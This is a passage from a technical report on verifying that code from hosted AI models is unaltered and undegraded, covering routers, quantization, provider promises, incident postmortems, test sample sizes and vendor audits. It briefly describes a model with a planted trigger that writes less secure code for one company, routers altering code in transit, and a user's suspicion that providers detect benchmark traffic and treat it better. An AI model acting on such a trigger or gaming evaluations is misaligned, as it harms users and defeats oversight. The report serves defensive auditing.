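# Verifying that a hosted model's generated code is unaltered and undegraded

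## What is promised, and where the code can be changed

Much new software contains code from a hosted model, an AI model that runs on someone else's computers and answers requests over a network. The company that runs the model, called the provider, may have trained it or may only host a model that another company trained. Many customers send their requests through a router, a service that offers many models at one address and passes each request to a provider hosting the chosen model. The returned text alone does not reliably show which model produced it, what settings were used, or whether anyone edited it on the way.

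Verifying such code means gathering evidence on those points. Engineers have long used some kinds of evidence, such as digital signatures and reproducible builds, for ordinary software. Other kinds are specific to AI models, whose answers vary between requests even when nothing has gone wrong. How useful the evidence is depends on where the code can change and what the provider promised.

### One request, from the weights to the release

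A developer at a small company needs a file-upload handler, the part of a web application that receives a visitor's file and saves it on the server. These handlers are a common source of security holes. The visitor controls the file's name, and if the code uses that name unchecked, a name like `../../app/settings.py` can overwrite a file outside the upload folder. The developer types the request into a coding tool, which sends it through a router to a hosted model. The model returns the handler inside a tool call, a structured instruction that the coding tool carries out, in this case by writing the code to a file. The developer commits the file to the company's repository, a build server packages the application, and the company signs and releases the package.

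Changes to the generated code can start in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. Whoever trained it could have planted unwanted behavior, or used training data that an outsider had tampered with. On the provider's machines, an engineer can load the wrong file by mistake, or the provider can load a cheaper model on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely replacements: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy, a variant with extra training, or a model from another family. It adds that the motive can be fairly innocent, since a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant has room.

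Quantization makes a model cheaper to serve by storing its weights at lower precision. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1. Eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values in that range and four bits allow 16, so a weight of 0.42 stays at about 0.420 with eight bits but moves to 0.467 with four. Practical methods space the values more cleverly, but they still round the weights. Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at four.

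Inference software then turns the weights into text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. For each position it computes a score *z* for every token the model knows, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the handler so far ends in `name =`, and at temperature 1 the model gives probability 0.70 to `secure_filename`, a Python function that removes the dangerous parts of a file name. It gives 0.25 to `file`, which begins an expression that uses the visitor's file name unchanged, and 0.05 to a third token. (The numbers are invented, and a real model might need several tokens for each name.) The software draws a random number between 0 and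 1. A number below 0.70 produces the safe line, and one between 0.70 and 0.95 produces the unsafe one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the probability of the safe line to 0.88. A sampling seed fixes the random draws so that a second run can repeat them. Some endpoints, the network addresses at which customers query a model, also return log-probabilities; for 0.70 the value is about −0.36.

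Two runs of the same unaltered model can produce a safe handler and an unsafe one. A small change in the arithmetic, from quantization or a bug, might shift a probability from 0.70 to 0.67, and a reader could not detect this from a single answer. The provider's engineers can introduce such a change by accident whenever they update the software, and someone with access to the machines could introduce one deliberately.

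The harness around the model consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the developer's own), memory handling, tools and settings. Part of it may run at the provider and part on the developer's machine, and the maker of the coding tool can change it without touching the model. The effort setting matters a good deal for code. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it governs how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back. Upgrading the model can lower effort without the developer noticing. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the default as high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a request that leaves the setting out runs one level lower on the newer model. A vendor could also turn the effort down to save money, and a malicious plug-in could add a line to the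 system prompt.

The router is the next place where the code can be changed. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption does not prevent this, because the router ends the client's encrypted connection, opens a separate one to the provider, and holds everything in plain text in between. The router could replace the call to `secure_filename` with the raw file name and leave the model's explanation unchanged. The router's owner may not be responsible, since attackers can compromise the router's software, as happened with two releases of the open-source router LiteLLM in March 2026.

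Even an honest router affects the result. OpenRouter's *Provider routing* describes the default procedure at one large service. OpenRouter gives each host a share of the traffic based on price, speed, reliability and whether the host's tool calls are well formed, then picks a host at random according to those shares. If the request fails, it tries another. Unless the customer forbids it, a host that does not support one of the customer's settings can still receive the request and ignore that setting. The same request for an upload handler, sent twice in separate conversations, may therefore reach two companies that run the model at different precision.

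The client carries out the tool call on the developer's machine. There, a formatter may rearrange the code, a malicious editor extension may tamper with it, or the developer may retype a line. Once the file is in the repository, anyone with write access can change it, either deliberately or through a careless merge. Engineers can detect changes to committed code with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Under the common SHA-256 method, the hash of `hello` begins 2cf24dba and the hash of `Hello` begins 185f8db3. The version-control system Git labels every commit with a hash that depends on the files and on the commits before it, so nobody can alter the handler in an old commit and keep the label. This protects the code only from the commit onward. If the router changed the file name handling an hour earlier, the hash is computed from the changed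 code and won't reveal the change.

The build server fetches the libraries that the application depends on and packages everything. A wrong library version can get in at this point, and an intruder on the server can add code that appears nowhere in the repository. The company then signs the package with a digital signature, which uses a private key and a public key. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the company raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, a user raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's hash. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which keeps outsiders from working out the private number. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly these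 bytes. It doesn't show how the bytes got there, so if the handler in the example were tampered with before signing, the company could still sign it and the signature would be valid.

### Four failures

Four kinds of problems can occur on this route, and evidence of one is often irrelevant to another.

In a substitution, a different model answers from the one the developer chose. In a misrun, the right model answers, but faulty software, a wrong setting or a poor harness makes its output worse. In an alteration in transit, somebody changes the finished answer at the router or at any later point before release. In the remaining failure, the promised model itself writes harmful code. This may be an ordinary mistake, like the draw that landed above 0.70, or the result of a trigger, a feature of the prompt that makes a model behave differently, for instance by writing less secure code for one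 particular company.

| Failure, taken alone | Promised weights? | Run as specified? | Delivered as generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right model, run or configured badly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer altered in transit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful code from the promised model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the case shown in the bottom row, a customer could confirm the model's identity, its settings and the integrity of every message, and still deploy an upload handler with a security vulnerability. Only examining the code itself could reveal the problem.

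Quantization does not fit neatly into the table. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed quantized copy as a substitution because the customer receives answers from a different distribution than the one advertised. An engineer at the provider might call it the same model in a cheaper configuration. Whether the provider stated a precision at all matters more than the label.

The table also shows why "unaltered" and "undegraded" are different claims. An answer is unaltered if its bytes are the ones the model generated and the model's weights are the ones the provider named. In principle, comparing hashes can settle this for a single answer. A service is undegraded if its quality is no worse than some earlier or promised level. Checking this takes many answers, because even a good model writes some bad code, and a bad model can write good code. Either claim can hold without the other. In August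 2025, an update to Anthropic's inference software made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for some requests over 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, though nobody had tampered with an answer. Conversely, a router that adds a line to the upload handler may leave it working exactly as before, so the altered code passes every quality test the company runs.

### What providers promise

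A provider promises at least a model name, but some names are tied to a specific model more firmly than others. Some are aliases that the provider points to newer models as they appear. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind the name `chat-latest` on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. In documentation from July 2026, Google promises to email customers two weeks before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names.

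A fixed version comes with a firmer promise. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. Customers cannot always tell from the name whether a version is fixed: `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one unchanging snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that release. Google promises less, stating only that its stable models "usually don't change".

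Anthropic also says that the weights stay fixed but the infrastructure around them can change, such as the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the sampling logic. Updates to this infrastructure occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". This seems slightly inconsistent with the undertaking about configuration, since many engineers would count sampling logic as configuration. The safest reading is that the promise covers only the weights. If the model starts writing the developer's upload handlers differently overnight under the same model ID, the most likely cause, on Anthropic's account, is an infrastructure update, which the promise permits.

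OpenAI comes closest to promising something about quality. Its reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, offers snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". However, the company gives no measure of consistency, and the list of snapshots contains only the undated name `gpt-6-astra`, so customers can't choose a dated version. OpenAI's *API Overview* calls model outputs "by their nature variable" and advises customers to use pinned versions and run their own evaluations. Consistency also only means staying the same, so a model that wrote the unsafe line a quarter of the time in both September and December would be consistent.

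Effort settings are part of what the customer buys, but they are loosely defined. GPT-6 Astra accepts five levels, from low to max, and Anthropic's recent models also have five. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a short answer at high effort does not break a promise. The levels also do not carry over between models. Anthropic calibrated Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Claude Sonnet 5's and recommends that customers measure again.

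Promises about precision mainly concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and several companies may host. OpenRouter lets a customer restrict a request to hosts that run the model at a chosen precision, with options from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, as well as "unknown". If the customer sets no filter, OpenRouter uses its default routing across all available hosts.

Providers are more exact about how long a model will remain available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, with exceptions for safety and compliance, and warns that it may give as little as two weeks' notice for a preview model. Retirement also limits how long testers can compare a model's output over time.

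Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the service and its outputs come "as is", the company does not warrant that outputs are accurate or free of errors, and the customer must judge whether they suit the purpose. OpenAI goes further in a version of its *Business Terms* that still covers ChatGPT Team, warranting that its services will conform "in all material respects" with its documentation. That would give the documentation some legal force, though a customer would have to show a material departure from a sentence about consistency. The same terms disclaim any warranty that content will be accurate, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating it. The buyer of the upload handler therefore has a fairly clear claim to a particular model but almost no claim to a secure handler.

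### What makes a promise testable

To test a hosted model's output, a tester needs to know what the provider promised. "Our most capable model" is too vague to compare anything against. A promise of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with 16-bit weights, at temperature 1 and with no added system prompt, fixes the probability of every token, apart from small differences in arithmetic between machines. Cai and colleagues frame the audit as a test of whether the endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as those of the specified model.

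To answer it, an auditor usually needs a reference model, which is a copy of the promised model run by the auditor or someone the auditor trusts. Suppose that this copy writes the safe line in 70 percent of upload handlers. The developer asks the endpoint for 100 handlers and decides to raise an alarm if 61 or fewer contain the safe line. Even if the endpoint serves the promised model, the alarm will go off by chance about 3 percent of the time. At this false positive rate, a company that repeats the test every day will wrongly accuse an honest provider about 11 times a year.

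Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real change. If the provider has swapped in a smaller model that writes the safe line 60 percent of the time, the test on 100 handlers detects the change in about 62 percent of attempts. If the provider has switched to a quantized copy that writes the safe line 67 percent of the time, the same test detects it in only about 12 percent, so passing the test is very weak evidence that the model is unaltered. With 2,000 handlers and an alarm at 1,361 or fewer safe lines, the false positive rate stays near 3 percent and the power against the quantized copy rises to about 85 percent. Small changes can therefore be detected, but only with many more requests. Even a justified alarm shows only that the answers differ from the reference, not whether the cause is a cheaper model or a faulty software update.

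All of this arithmetic starts from the 70 percent. Anyone with enough hardware can measure that number for an open-weights model by downloading and running it, but customers can't obtain it independently for a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. The provider could publish a hash of its weights file, but customers receive only text, so they have no file to check against the hash. Anthropic also forbids customers to reverse engineer or duplicate its services, which rules out copying the model's behavior into a model of their own.

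Customers of closed models also have less to inspect. OpenAI does not let them set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra or read its log-probabilities, so they must work from the text alone. In an earlier guide, OpenAI described a response field called `system_fingerprint`, which labels the configuration behind each answer. If the label, the sampling seed and the request all match, the outputs should "mostly be identical". The label helps customers spot updates that the provider chooses to disclose, but it depends on the provider to report its own configuration accurately.

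Two partial substitutes for a reference model remain. The first is the same model on another platform. Several companies sell access to the same closed model, and Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, as it stood in October 2025, stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. A developer can therefore send the same request to Anthropic and to Amazon's cloud and compare the answers. A difference would show that there is a fault on one side but not which side, and the comparison would miss a fault that both share. The second substitute is the endpoint's own earlier output. A developer who saves a few thousand generated upload handlers in the first week can detect a later change, but cannot know whether the model that answered that week was the promised one.

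## Provider incident reports and the difficulty of measuring decline

A provider can inspect things its customers never see, such as its server logs and the exact settings behind each request, so its incident reports give customers details they could hardly have found themselves. Anthropic published two long incident reports about its Claude models, in September 2025 and April 2026. Together they describe six changes that made answers worse. In all six cases, Anthropic served the right model but ran it incorrectly. For most of them, the company's tests did not detect the problem while users complained for weeks.

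### Three inference faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes that summer's complaints to three separate faults. The longest-lasting was a routing error that began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

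The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A developer comparing the same model on two platforms would have been looking for a real difference, but a tiny one for most of August.

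On August 25, a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers (TPUs are Google's AI chips) introduced a more visible fault. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. A syntax error is fairly harmless for a developer because the program does not run, so the mistake is noticed immediately.

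The remaining fault could produce unsafe code that looks normal. Claude's software discards the least likely candidates before drawing a token at random. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the software discard the most likely candidate instead. In the upload handler example, losing the safe function this way would raise the chance of the unsafe line from 25% to 83%. Nothing in the postmortem shows that this happened in security-sensitive code.

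In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been masking a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a customer who repeated a suspicious request might well have received a normal answer. (A later section covers systematic re-running to catch such faults.) Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there on September 4, then withdrew it from Opus 3 on September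 12 after user reports that fitted the same pattern.

Anthropic normally checks a software update with benchmarks, spot checks and a trial on a small group of servers. The benchmarks missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company knew that complaints were rising, but nobody connected the jump on August 29 with that day's load balancing change. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on September 12 that the company had found the root causes and deployed mitigations. The full account followed on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began.

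### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next wave of complaints to three changes in the Claude Code harness. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile and announced the change in a dialog inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the decision.

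The March 26 change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour of inactivity, engineers wrote code to delete the old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. For example, suppose Claude concludes that the upload handler must clean file names in one shared function, and the developer then leaves for over an hour. When the session resumes, Claude can still see its edits but not the reasons for them, so it may clean the names a second time or undo the first fix. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. They also reached their usage limits faster, because the deletions prevented the system from reusing stored parts of the conversation.

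The bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Most tests never leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They shipped the fix on April 10. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when they later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories to review, but Opus 4.6 did not.

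When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, because the new model tended to be wordy. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The company does not say how many tasks that evaluation had or whether 3% means percentage points. Anyone who runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to fall by chance, but a matching fall on two models makes chance less likely here.

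Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded that the complaints had been justified and that the models themselves were not to blame.

### What complaints, session logs and internal tests caught

| Change | Days in effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 | Complaints, which grew after the share of misrouted requests rose |
| Improbable tokens in answers | 8 | Investigation that followed the complaints |
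| Most likely token discarded | 10 to 18 | Same investigation, then complaints about Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | 34 | Known from internal tests; complaints led to the reversal |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 15 | Complaints |
| Limit on length | 4 | Broader internal evaluation |

The length limit is the only unexpected loss that an internal evaluation exposed, and Anthropic ran that evaluation because users were already complaining. Complaints can reveal faults that averages hide, because a fault that repeatedly hits a few users hardly changes a benchmark score, but those users notice it.

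Complaints can also multiply when there is no large fault. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation as a rival explanation, in which people get used to a tool that once impressed them and begin to notice its flaws. A case at OpenAI partly fits this. In autumn 2025, users of its coding tool Codex reported a decline, and the company assigned engineers to investigate full time. They moved all internal use onto the customers' setup, removed more than 60 feature switches and sorted through over 100 reports a day. Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), written for the team, reported no conclusive large issue but some smaller ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the engineers retired it. Codex was summarizing long conversations more often to save space, and accuracy fell with each summary. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a sampling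 bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. Customers had also begun to attach more outside tools to Codex, so part of the change came from how they used it.

Customers can use session logs to check their impressions of decline. In April 2026 a senior director at the chip maker AMD posted an analysis of Claude Code logs, which the tool stores on the user's own machine. BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026) reported that the analysis covered more than 6,800 sessions. Measured reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, and file reads per edit had dropped from 6.6 to 2.0, which suggests that Claude was reading less code before changing it.

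Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on Hacker News as bcherny. He pointed out that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from the display and therefore from the stored logs, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model was thinking less. He also named two real changes: the lower default effort, which he dated to March 3, and "adaptive thinking", introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to think. A user called noxa, who claimed to have written the analysis, replied that reasoning stayed shallow even at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. Noxa accused Anthropic of hiding the reasoning so that customers would not notice.

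The hidden text weakens the figure for reasoning depth but doesn't affect the count of file reads, since tool calls stayed in the logs. That count has a different weakness, because the January and March sessions involved different work on a growing body of code, and nobody had given the old and new versions of the tool the same tasks.

Cherny later examined five transcripts from another customer, who had sent every request at high effort. Writing as bcherny, he said that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The customer did so and reported equally poor results. Anthropic's postmortem of April 23 does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, and the earliest change it does list came after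 the decline that the AMD analysis measured in late February. Public evidence does not show whether the investigation cleared adaptive thinking or the company left an open question out of its report.

### How many tasks it takes to see a decline

Suppose a coding tool passes 60% of a large pool of test tasks and a fault lowers this to 57%. A tester who runs a fresh random sample before and after the change needs about this many tasks in each period:

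*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The term in square brackets measures how much each task's result varies by chance. For a fall from 60% to 57%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4851 / 0.0009, or about 4,200 tasks per period. At an assumed $2.50 per task in model fees, the two rounds cost about $21,000. A fall from 60% to 50% takes only about 385 tasks per period. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

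The same formula helps explain why Anthropic's benchmarks missed the routing error in early August 2025. With one request per task, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower a 60% pass rate to about 59.5%, even if every misrouted request failed. Detecting that drop would take about 164,000 tasks in each period. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 420 tasks in each period would have been enough.

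Independent trackers use far smaller samples. The site Marginlab runs 50 tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro through Claude Code and combines them into weekly and monthly results. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change counts as significant at about 13.8 percentage points for a day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350 and 2.3 points for a month's 1,400. If the pass rate fell from 60% to 57%, the change would cross the daily threshold on about 7% of days, compared with about 5% if nothing had changed. Comparing two months of 1,400 tasks each would reveal the fall about 36% of the time.

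In January 2026 Marginlab's tracker raised an alert, and Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed that a harness fault had entered on January 26 and that the team had removed it on January 28. The tracker may have caught this fault, but two days yield only 100 tasks, too few to reveal a drop smaller than about ten points. On April 6 a Hacker News user, StanAngeleff, noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker showed "Nominal", although Claude Code was by then running at lower default effort and discarding reasoning in resumed sessions. An automated benchmark presumably never pauses for an hour, so it would not have triggered the loss of reasoning. Another user in that discussion suspected that providers recognize benchmark traffic and treat it better, but offered no evidence. Providers would find it harder to single out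 customers who test with their own tasks through ordinary accounts.

Testers can get much more out of the same budget by pairing, or running identical tasks before and after. If 40% of tasks always pass, 20% always fail and the other 40% pass half the time, the overall pass rate is 60%. A fault that lowers the pass rate of that last group from 50% to 42.5% lowers the overall rate to 57%. With pairing, the tasks that always pass or always fail cancel out because they give the same result both times. Of all tasks, 11.5% go from pass to fail and 8.5% from fail to pass. The quantity in the square bracket falls from 0.485 to 0.199, which reduces the number of tasks needed from about 4,200 to about 1,740.

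Repeating each task makes a decline easier to detect. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro is named after, criticized Marginlab's use of 50 tasks a day in the same thread as Thariq and recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day. With the invented mix above, running each task five times before and after the change would detect the three-point fall about 74% of the time, and running each ten times would detect it about 96% of the time. Strictly, the result would apply only to those 300 tasks, which may not resemble a given company's work.

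Comparing scores from different sets of tasks can make an unchanged model look worse. In April 2026 the benchmark BridgeBench publicized a large drop in Claude Opus 4.6's score between two runs as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. As BlockPort reported, the runs used different task sets, and the scores on the tasks they shared were similar.

Daily testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a service that never changes has a 79% chance of triggering at least one in 30 days. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 30, which keeps the risk for the whole month at roughly 5%. Each daily test then needs about 8,600 unpaired tasks in each period to detect the three-point fall with the same power, which is more than most customers can pay for. These costs are one reason researchers have developed detectors that track log-probabilities and other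 signals, which a later section describes.

Security firms' figures from the same weeks need similar care. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completion rates. A modest sample could confirm a fall that large, but the article gives neither the number of tasks nor the method. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Establishing a one-point difference would take about 39,000 unpaired tasks per model. The comparison is also between two models, so it does not measure the effect of the spring's changes to Claude Code.

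### Requests sent to a weaker model

OpenAI deliberately sent some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors checked for signs of risky cybersecurity work and rerouted flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors sometimes flagged legitimate work. They might, for example, have flagged a developer's request for tests that attack an upload handler with hostile file names.

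*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes the switch from a subscriber's perspective. The subscriber reported that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on February 12. After turning on detailed logging, the subscriber found that the log of a completed response listed `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` as the model. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, only the newest test version of its command-line tool notified users of rerouting, with other products to follow within days. Customers could regain access by verifying their identity, but this subscriber reported that the rerouting came back after they had done so.

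According to a policy passage that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, requests made through OpenAI's API would fail with the error code `cyber_policy` instead of being rerouted. A failed request is inconvenient, but it leaves no doubt about which model wrote the code. Rerouted subscribers had accepted code from a model they had not been promised. This was a substitution, even though OpenAI's public documentation described the practice.

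The log line was conclusive because OpenAI had put the true model name in it. A provider that wanted to hide a substitution could return the requested name instead. Recording this field for every request is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and reveals openly labeled switches, but a matching name is weak evidence that the promised model produced the response.

### Denials, distrust and faults that stay hidden

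Anthropic denied deliberate degradation in both of its reports. In 2025 it said it did not reduce quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Many users did not believe it. Nolan reported canceled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that they were largely to blame for poor results. A widespread theory was that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it.

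The circumstances gave the theory some support. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Lower effort makes the model process less text per request, and deleting old reasoning was also meant to cut costs. But Anthropic told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that some developers said the company had made that change quietly. A spokesperson replied that the public list of updates had included it. One developer who responded to bcherny had still missed the announcement and lost about a day fixing poor output.

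The dispute is partly about what counts as degrading a model. Anthropic knew that medium effort scored slightly lower and chose it anyway for speed. The company regards this as a product setting that left the weights unchanged, which is consistent with what it promises for a fixed model ID. A customer who pays the same price for a less capable tool may reasonably call it a downgrade. The rest of the dispute is about Anthropic's motives, which no outsider has the records to check.

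Incident reports also come from a biased sample of incidents. A provider can describe only the faults it has found, and it usually publishes when enough customers have complained that it feels pressure to respond. The routing error of August 2025 affected fewer than one request in a hundred for more than three weeks, and Anthropic might never have investigated it if the load balancing change had not made it worse. The 2025 postmortem mentions the missing-token problem of December 2024 only as background, because the workaround for it had been hiding another bug. The lack of an incident report in late 2024 therefore did not mean that Claude was free of faults.

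## Field studies of third-party hosts, resellers and routers

Researchers can test a hosted model without the provider's cooperation by buying access like any other customer. Between late 2025 and November 2026, several groups did this at companies that host other firms' open-weight models, resellers of closed models, and routers. Their tests can expose sellers that would never publish an incident report. But buyers see only answers, bills and a few labels, so researchers often can't tell what caused a strange result.

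### Companies that host Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained the open-weight model Kimi K2 and sells access to it. At least a dozen other companies host the same model, and users noticed that its tool calls were less reliable in some places than in others. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares these hosts with the developer's own service on 4,000 requests. One score measures whether the host's model makes tool calls on the same requests as Moonshot's:

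*F*₁ = 2*B* / (*H* + *M*)

Moonshot scores a host as 2*B*/(*H* + *M*), where *H* is the number of requests on which the host's model makes a tool call, *M* is the number for Moonshot's own service, and *B* is the number on which both do. In a test of K2 0905 on November 15, 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,274 tool calls and the host Nebius made 644. Nebius scored 50.6%, which implies that both made a tool call on about 485 requests. No host should be expected to score 100%, because the model picks its tokens at random. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, the scores averaged 84%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%.

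The other score is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. A coding tool cannot carry out a malformed call, so an upload handler sent in one would never be written to the developer's files.

| Where K2 0905 ran | Agreement with Moonshot | Correctly formatted tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM, standard software | 80% or more | 76% |
| SGLang, standard software | 80% or more | 73% |
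| Together | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

More than a quarter of Together's tool calls were malformed, probably because it lacked guided encoding, which restricts the model to tokens that keep the call in the right format, rather than because it served a cheaper model. vLLM and SGLang, free programs that many hosts use to run models, did almost as badly with the genuine weights, and Moonshot AI advises every host to add guided encoding. Results also varied between models at the same host. On the same day, DeepInfra formatted every call correctly with K2 0905 but only 87% with the newer K2 Thinking, while Together did better with K2 Thinking than with K2 0905. This looks more like setup errors than a policy of serving cheaper copies. Groq's and Nebius's low agreement scores are harder to explain, and their cause is not clear from the published figures.

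Some of the trouble came from Moonshot's side. The labels on earlier tool calls in K2's input are supposed to follow a particular pattern. Moonshot's service corrected wrong labels before they reached the model, so the company never had the problem that other hosts had. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who tried to reproduce Moonshot's results recommends that hosts use copies of K2 with an updated chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the model's input text. A host that had downloaded the earlier copy could have served exactly the promised weights and still appeared to be cheating.

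Moonshot widened its tests in 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong settings, such as the temperature. Its engineers then found further differences between its own service and other hosts, which they called "widespread". The new tests check the settings first and then run longer tasks, including competition mathematics, because damage from quantization can be visible in long answers when it isn't in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers use them.

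Moonshot competes with the companies it grades, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* directs readers to Moonshot's paid service. But Moonshot has published the testing program and half of the original test requests, so a host or customer who doubts the results can repeat much of the comparison.

### Unofficial resellers

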